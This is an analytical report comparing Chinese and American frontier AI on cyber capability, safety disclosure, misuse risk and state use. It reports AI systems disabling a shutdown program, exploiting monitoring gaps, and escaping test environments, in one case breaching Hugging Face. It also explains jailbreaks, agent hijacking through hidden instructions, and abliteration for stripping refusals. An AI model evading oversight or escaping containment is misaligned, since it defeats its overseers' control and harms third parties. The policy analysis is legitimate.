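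AISI also ran simulated network attacks, which it calls cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

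The overall estimate of 4 to 7 months combines the two kinds of test. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though more attempts may not help a model that keeps stalling at the same step. AISI based these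 figures on advertised prices and ran the Chinese models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns against applying the results outside cybersecurity, or assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

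### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar result for GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged the Chinese model to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking, a dangerous skill, than in general ability.

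On 20 July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Kimi K3 could cut the American lead to weeks. Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. Part of the test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model is told what each flaw is and must turn it into a working attack, scoring points for each stage it reaches, up to being able to run any code on the target.

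| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full attacks, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average score for the American models, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 completed no full attacks. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, and ordinary customers would get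 less help from the American ones.

A model can come within months of the frontier on one set of hacking tasks and fail completely on another, partly because an attacker has to do two different things. The attacker must first find a weakness in a program, such as a place where it accepts more data than it has room for, and then build an exploit, which is input that uses the weakness to take control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

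Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software that other AI tools had already examined. Software makers reported a far larger number of serious flaws after Mythos Preview came out, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use, so more searching may explain some of the increase. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main improvements were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

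A claim that GLM-5.2 or its successor GLM-5.3 matches Mythos-class models at finding flaws could therefore be true even though GLM-5.2 never completed an exploit in the joint test. Matching them would matter a great deal to defenders, who need to find flaws to fix them, but it would be poor evidence that China has a model as capable as Mythos at attack. Recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is also easier than searching millions of lines of code for a new one, so anyone making such a claim needs to specify how much help the model had.

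In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of the two models' attack skills on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the skill of openly available models had risen. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro in October, between four and five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so it would also be reasonable to count from April, which gives a lag of about six and a half months.

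### General indexes in late 2026

K3.1 Pro also did well outside cybersecurity. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that it ranked fourth in the world and cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out the month before.

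By early December the gap was 11 to 12 points again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The most likely reason is that American developers had released stronger models in the meantime. A launch-day ranking shows a trailing developer when it is closest to the leaders. On another new measure, the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model after 93 days. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on the same index, so a rich American company with easy access to chips can be further behind the frontier than a Chinese one.

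### What public comparisons miss

Outsiders can test only the models they can access. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that China might well have very good unreleased models, and that it was arrogant to assume otherwise (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). American developers hold models back too. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Release dates therefore depend on developers' caution as well as their skill, and scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing in the United States hides about a month of the American lead.

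A developer may also publish a weaker model than the best one it has. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so AISI's results may understate what Moonshot could do internally.

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the tests involved images or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. scaling01 accepts that K3 matched American models at coding, but not that it was better overall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems missing from Moonshot's list, K3 scored lower than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

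Models can also do better on well-known tests than on new ones because developers train for the well-known ones. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of CAISI's May evaluation of a DeepSeek model, one participant thought DeepSeek had tuned the model to public tests, since it did worse on private ones. The same person offered a less flattering interpretation, that the US government had found American models to be best on tests only it could run. Developers can't tune models to secret tests, but nobody else can check the results either. AISI's findings are useful here because they come from a different government and agree closely with CAISI's on GLM-5.2.

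### Why the gap is this size

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much computing power as China. Anthropic says that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that are banned from sale to China.

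Schneider says such a large advantage produces a lead of only a few months because training a model takes much less computing power than running it for millions of users. A country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them to train one excellent model, but it cannot use that model as widely. He estimates that the lag between the best models has gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12 and down to about six since ChatGPT appeared. He therefore thinks the lag is a poor guide to how much each country gains from AI. Whether it is also a poor guide for the argument from rivalry depends on the danger in question. Stealing secrets from a few important networks might take a modest number of chips, whereas automating an economy would take a vast number.

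Talent explains little of the gap, since even Anthropic lists talent and data among China's strengths. Schneider expects differences in research skill and data to cancel out over time. Opinions differ more on China's data at present. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the data and the chips for a competitive frontier model.

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the recent gains of Chinese models. Since the autumn of 2025, they have risen faster than American models on the Artificial Analysis index despite having less computing power behind them. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of this, but also suggests that followers have an easier task because the leader has shown what works, that the skills in the index are easy to train for, and that the growth comparison used the two Chinese companies that were growing fastest.

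In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers released no major flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Critics took the pause as proof that these developers had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 calls the most direct counterexample. 佘 also reports Moonshot's position that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design. K3.1 Pro does show that Moonshot could improve a model after the defences were strengthened, but it is K3 with additional training, so it would still contain anything K3 had learned from American models.

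The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation could also explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at coding. American services refuse many requests for working attacks, so anyone collecting their answers would get plenty of good code but few exploits. But K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's networks suggest that Moonshot found another way to teach those skills.

### Forecasts of the lead

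Anthropic hopes tighter controls will give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, roughly two to four times the lag that most analysts measured in 2026. A 24-month lead would also be well above the largest gap Epoch AI recorded since 2023, which was 14 months.

Extending the trends of 2026 gives contradictory forecasts. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but would never catch up on the Epoch index because Anthropic's scores were rising faster than those of any Chinese developer. Both calculations use only a few recent models, so a single unusual release can change them considerably. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

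By late November, some observers expected the lag to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months and named export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the causes. EconoTimes reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, might not appear until 2027 because of American limits on computing, and that the interval between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Such delays would move the American lead towards the lower end of Anthropic's range. K3.1 Pro came out before the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips in foreign data centres, so its results cannot show the rule's effect.

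## Whether a Chinese developer would be more dangerous

An American lead of a few months makes the world safer only if a Chinese developer would do more harm than an American one with the same capability. The extra harm could arise in three ways. The developer's systems might cause unintended damage because it tested or controlled them badly. Criminals and other outsiders might misuse its models because the safeguards are weak or the weights are public. Or the Chinese government might use a capable model for repression or war.

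People who call Chinese AI dangerous often switch between these claims, though each needs its own evidence. The number of safety tests a developer publishes is some evidence about the risk of accidents, but not about what the Chinese army would do with a model. The claims also call for different remedies. Someone who mainly fears accidents should want American developers to share their safety techniques with Chinese ones, but someone who fears the Chinese army has a reason to keep those techniques secret, since they would make the army's AI systems more dependable.

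### Accidents

Safety evaluations test whether a model will behave dangerously, for example by deceiving its users, resisting a shutdown or helping someone make a weapon. In *2028*, Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from such tests, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese laboratories now worry about safety, but says the laboratories' practices still fall short of American ones.

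A larger count appeared in October 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Developers had published the results by launch day for only nine models, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

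A company that tests its flagship carefully and then releases twenty small variants without publishing tests of them would do well in a count of companies but badly in a count of releases. Some companies may also test in private. Neither figure comes with an American equivalent, so they cannot show how much the countries differ. But customers who wanted to know on launch day whether a new Chinese model was safe almost never had published test results to consult.

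The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades both American and Chinese companies. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, got a D, the same grade as China's DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D minus.

The institute's next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), praised Anthropic for its detailed safety framework and its tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. It noted that five American companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Earlier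 in 2026, Anthropic had also dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The timing of the new frameworks suggests that law accounts for part of the American advantage in disclosure. American politicians usually bring up China when arguing against such laws.

Tests of how models behave are better evidence about accidents than frameworks, which are only indirect evidence. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than its predecessors but could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit gaps in the monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). Two months earlier the American security company Frontier Security had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government environment for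 testing hacking skills.

American models have broken out of test environments too. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which covered the Kimi K3 escape, mentions similar breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the clearest case, which became public in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in its investigation.

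OpenAI, a leading American developer, caused the breach while trying to measure risk, and the damage reached a company that had nothing to do with the test. This does not prove that OpenAI is more careless than Moonshot or Z.ai. A developer that never tests its models for hacking will never have such a test go wrong, and comparisons leave out incidents that companies keep quiet. A more capable system can also escape from an environment that would have held a weaker one, so the developer in the lead may have the first serious accident even if it is also the most careful.

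### Misuse by outsiders

The most quoted figure on Chinese safeguards comes from the US government. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test it made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

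CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those running on frontier American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

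CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Anthropic cites an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from April 2026, which found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than frontier American models.

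CAISI's later results are less one-sided. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

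GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2.

It was least likely to refuse when asked to build attacks. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working exploit, and it never refused. Unlike the 30 hacking requests, these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Safeguards that work only when users reveal their intent give little protection against users who hide it. Kimi K3 had the same weakness. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack networks. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once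 someone had given it access.

When CAISI tested safeguards, it used the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters that check requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections Z.ai may add to its service. This is the right comparison for an attacker who can download the model, but it may make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it is when used through Z.ai.

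Even these results understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model, because CAISI measured only what users could get through prompts. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppresses it.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on hacker forums have shared ways to get past GLM-5.2's limits, and that some found it was enough to claim they wanted to protect their company from attack. OpenAI can ban an attacker it catches using ChatGPT, but Z.ai cannot ban people who run GLM-5.2 themselves.

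How much this matters depends on what the models know. In its 2026 report *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. A good score on written questions does not show that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, but it makes the poor results on refusing biological questions more worrying.

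The argument about misuse is therefore strong, but it mostly concerns open weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, and people can strip its safeguards in the same way. Chinese developers currently pose the larger risk because they publish the weights of more capable models than American developers do. Publishing weights is a business decision that companies in either country could change.

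### GLM-5.3 and the delayed weights

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. It gave a small group of partners access first. Z.ai had built the model by further training GLM-5.2's base model. It wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". In the company's own tests, the model was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them.

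Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and planned to offer its most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

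Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and about three days early. The date comes from the model's Hugging Face listing, as reported in noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology website. The model card does not give the date.

The partners had a short time to find and repair flaws before everyone else got the model. After that, the safeguards protected only Z.ai's own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published model. Under the model's licence, only businesses that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review, and they are not the most likely attackers. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came without this condition, and by 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, almost five times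 as many as the full model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been stricter with their best hacking models, requiring organisations to register before using them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this requirement with Z.ai's temporary restriction. Z.ai published only capability scores in the model card, with no safety results. A model card like that would not improve China's record in SemiAnalysis's count.

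Even so, the delay is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers ignore these dangers. Z.ai recognised that its model had become better at hacking than intended, said so publicly and delayed a release it could not reverse. Two months later, Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. These precautions may not be enough, but American developers take the same kind.

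### Chinese rules and official warnings

Chinese developers must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The process resembles a licensing regime, according to the review of 2024 in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The authorities test for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or AI systems that escape human control. Frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority. Because companies work on what regulators check, even strict regulation may do little to reduce the risks of catastrophic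 misuse and loss of control.

Several people also told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. Many of them want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because a developer short of chips has to choose between testing one model and training the next. If they are right, export controls that lengthen the American lead also make the trailing developer less careful.

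Official Chinese guidance has moved closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body, which reflected growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control over AI. A third version followed in September 2026, according to Concordia AI. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed think tank, expanded its safety tests to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). Its earlier tests had found serious risks in Chinese models, but it published most of the results without naming the models (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so customers and foreign governments could not tell which ones to avoid.

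Binding rules have moved more slowly. In October 2025 China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law promising better monitoring of AI risks and safety oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support, not among the duties of companies. Measures from April 2026 go further by requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

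AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy in other countries too. It also reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks and the results of its own evaluations.

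The Chinese government has so far allowed developers to publish their most capable weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have judged the models too weak to be a serious danger, or decided that wide use of Chinese technology abroad was worth the risk.

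China's leaders have nevertheless begun to talk about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping did so in a speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control in connection with AI specifically. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford University, doubted that Xi meant the same thing as safety researchers, who worry that AI systems will pursue aims nobody gave them.

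In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not require anyone to test a model, and it may have been aimed partly at foreign negotiators. But Chinese officials look to Qiushi for the party's priorities, so people in China who want stricter rules can now cite it in support.

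The Chinese Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry about AI systems that nobody can control, because it is preoccupied with keeping power. Some people who fear such systems expect the Chinese government to intervene sooner than the US government would. This assumes that Chinese leaders would learn of a problem in time, but engineers in an authoritarian system may be afraid to report it, and their managers may be afraid to pass it on. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be the new coronavirus.

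### Use by the Chinese state

Even perfect safety work would not remove the worry about how the Chinese government would use frontier AI, because a well-controlled model does what its user wants. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. It expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. It adds that China has exported surveillance technology to other autocrats, who have used it to stifle dissent.

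Anthropic also says that the People's Liberation Army is already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The Center for a New American Security considers leading Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that their energy use and slow response times had so far prevented wide deployment. This evidence suggests that the army is interested in frontier models but was still making limited use of them in 2026.

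The evidence of repression is strong, but it gives little reason to reach a capability first. The surveillance in Xinjiang began years before today's language models. A police force can read millions of private messages with a model six months or a year behind the best. An American lead would therefore do little for people in China, whom Amodei himself describes as the most likely victims. Limiting how many chips the Chinese police can get might do more, because mass surveillance takes a lot of computing power.

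Critics of Anthropic's position argue that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that a government can be brutal at home without threatening other countries. They say that anyone who claims foreigners should fear Chinese AI therefore has to show that China is aggressive abroad.

There is some evidence that a Chinese developer would be more dangerous. China claims Taiwan and has refused to rule out taking it by force, and Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of hacking corporations and government agencies around the world. But China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. China's record may partly reflect military weakness, in which case it is a poor guide to what the government would do with a large advantage. China's form of government may also matter, since a leader who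 faces no elections or free press can take a country to war with less opposition.

The United States needs the same scrutiny. A Chinese planner could fairly see Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of alignment as reckless. The editors who published a Chinese translation of the think tank's report complained that much of the world depends on American operating systems, payment networks and satellite navigation, and that Washington can use this dependence as a weapon, as when it restricted Russia's access to some American software after the invasion of Ukraine. A country that comes to depend on American AI would be exposed to the same pressure.

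Democracies can correct abuses in ways that China cannot. In 2013 newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelation that the US National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. An appeals court found that the programme exceeded what the law allowed, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A similar sequence of events seems very unlikely in China. But the reforms did much less for foreigners, and the agency continued to monitor communications abroad.

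Anthropic's reasoning also implies that such protections could weaken. If AI lets authoritarian rulers manage with fewer willing officials and soldiers, it would do the same for an American president who wanted to abuse power. The advantage of a democratic lead therefore depends on courts, legislators and journalists who can still see how the government uses AI and stop abuses. Politicians who cite China to argue for less oversight weaken the best reason for preferring an American lead.

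## What would follow if a rival state built such a model first

Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to "further penetrate" critical American infrastructure. As "further" implies, Chinese hackers were already inside some of that infrastructure without such a model, so a fair estimate of the danger counts only the extra harm the model would have made possible.

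Suppose a Chinese laboratory had finished a model of this level in October 2025, six months before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April. For grave harm to follow, five things would have had to happen:

1. The Chinese state learns what the model can do.
2. It gets access before foreign defenders do.
3. It uses the flaws the model finds for attack and does not have them repaired.
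4. The model gives Chinese hackers useful flaws that they did not already have.
5. Those flaws stay unpatched long enough for the hackers to use them.

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about one in three. They are not quite independent, because a government's decision to keep the model secret would make steps 2, 3 and 5 more likely to occur together.

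### How Chinese officials would find out

Under Chinese law, the state might have learned of the flaws sooner than it learned of the model. Since September 2021, companies that do business in China have had to report flaws in their software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of finding them. They must also keep logs of the reports they receive for at least six months, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the two-day duty as current law.

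According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency centre, which runs a database that selected partners can read. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor with ties to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. An interview on the radio programme The World (2024) described an American equivalent in which everyone would have to report flaws to the agency that defends civilian networks, and the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) would be partners with access to its database.

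The duty seems to cover flaws that researchers find in other companies' products too. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, apparently because the company had been slow to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) warned that the rules could send flaws to the ministry long before the rest of the industry heard of them. A laboratory that tested a new model on real software would therefore have had to report any flaws it found, even if it told officials nothing about the model.

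Officials might have been slower to grasp what the model itself could do. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, predicted that developers would informally ask regulators before releasing something dangerous. But one contributor noted that the government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biological skills, and that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had come out without visible scrutiny. In October 2025, officials would also have had no American example to alert them. Even the laboratory might have been surprised, since Anthropic says that some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training.

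### Attack or repair

Chinese intelligence has a record of using software flaws for attack. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security uses flaws submitted to the government for espionage, often through contractors. Cary and Del Rosso also cite evidence from 2017 that the ministry withheld critical flaws from its public database so that hackers could use them. These sources are American and describe a secretive adversary, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with the design of the reporting system.

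Keeping software flaws secret for use in attacks would also put China at risk, because its banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. If the ministry keeps a flaw in Linux secret, Chinese servers stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. It could quietly warn a few important organisations, but a patch sent to thousands of Chinese companies would reveal the flaw to anyone who compared the old code with the new. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* predicts that this risk will fall as China replaces American technology in its own networks.

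American agencies face the same choice. They weigh each flaw's value to intelligence against public safety in a formal process that, according to Recorded Future, generally favours disclosure. But the NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years before the tool that exploited it leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers in British hospitals.

A Chinese government with a Mythos-level model would most likely have used it both to secure its own systems and to find ways into other countries' systems. In one of ChinaTalk's imagined scenarios, ministries and the national grid operator check their own systems while the Ministry of State Security searches for flaws to use abroad. That would still be dangerous for other countries, but China's hackers could no longer rely on any flaw that China had repaired in software that other countries also use.

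### What the model would have added

China had plenty of hackers and plenty of software flaws for them to exploit. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that even if the bureau's entire cyber staff worked only on China, Chinese hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that supply flaws to the Ministry of State Security. Together the companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

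Chinese hackers also accomplish much without secret flaws, relying heavily on known ones that victims have not patched. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has not patched. Recorded Future counted twelve zero-days in reported Chinese operations in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in 2025 up to the time of its report, out of 104 worldwide that year. The lower counts since 2023 may mean that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis, as Recorded Future suspects, or that investigators are missing more of the attacks.

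The weak point in this large system is its supply of skilled hackers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that China depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical American weaknesses. The army has looked for ways to automate this work for years. According to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*, a team from one of the army's universities won China's first contest for automated hacking tools in 2017, and the military was running its own contests within two years.

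Mythos Preview would have eased that shortage. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, said that models of this class did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. According to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 200 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, though they may have found some of these because they were searching more heavily.

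A Chinese agency could not easily have matched that figure, because Anthropic's partners could search their own source code. An outsider would have source code only for open software, and would have to analyze most of Windows by working backwards from the compiled program. However, Cary and Del Rosso note that the reporting rules sometimes give the Chinese state access to companies' internal code.

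The bigger gain for China might have come from flaws it already knew about. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview improved most clearly at building exploits, and two of Anthropic's partners reported that it could chain several minor flaws into one serious attack. The Chinese government receives reports of about 1,800 non-critical flaws a year, and a model with that ability could turn some of those it has neglected into weapons.

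### How long a flaw stays useful

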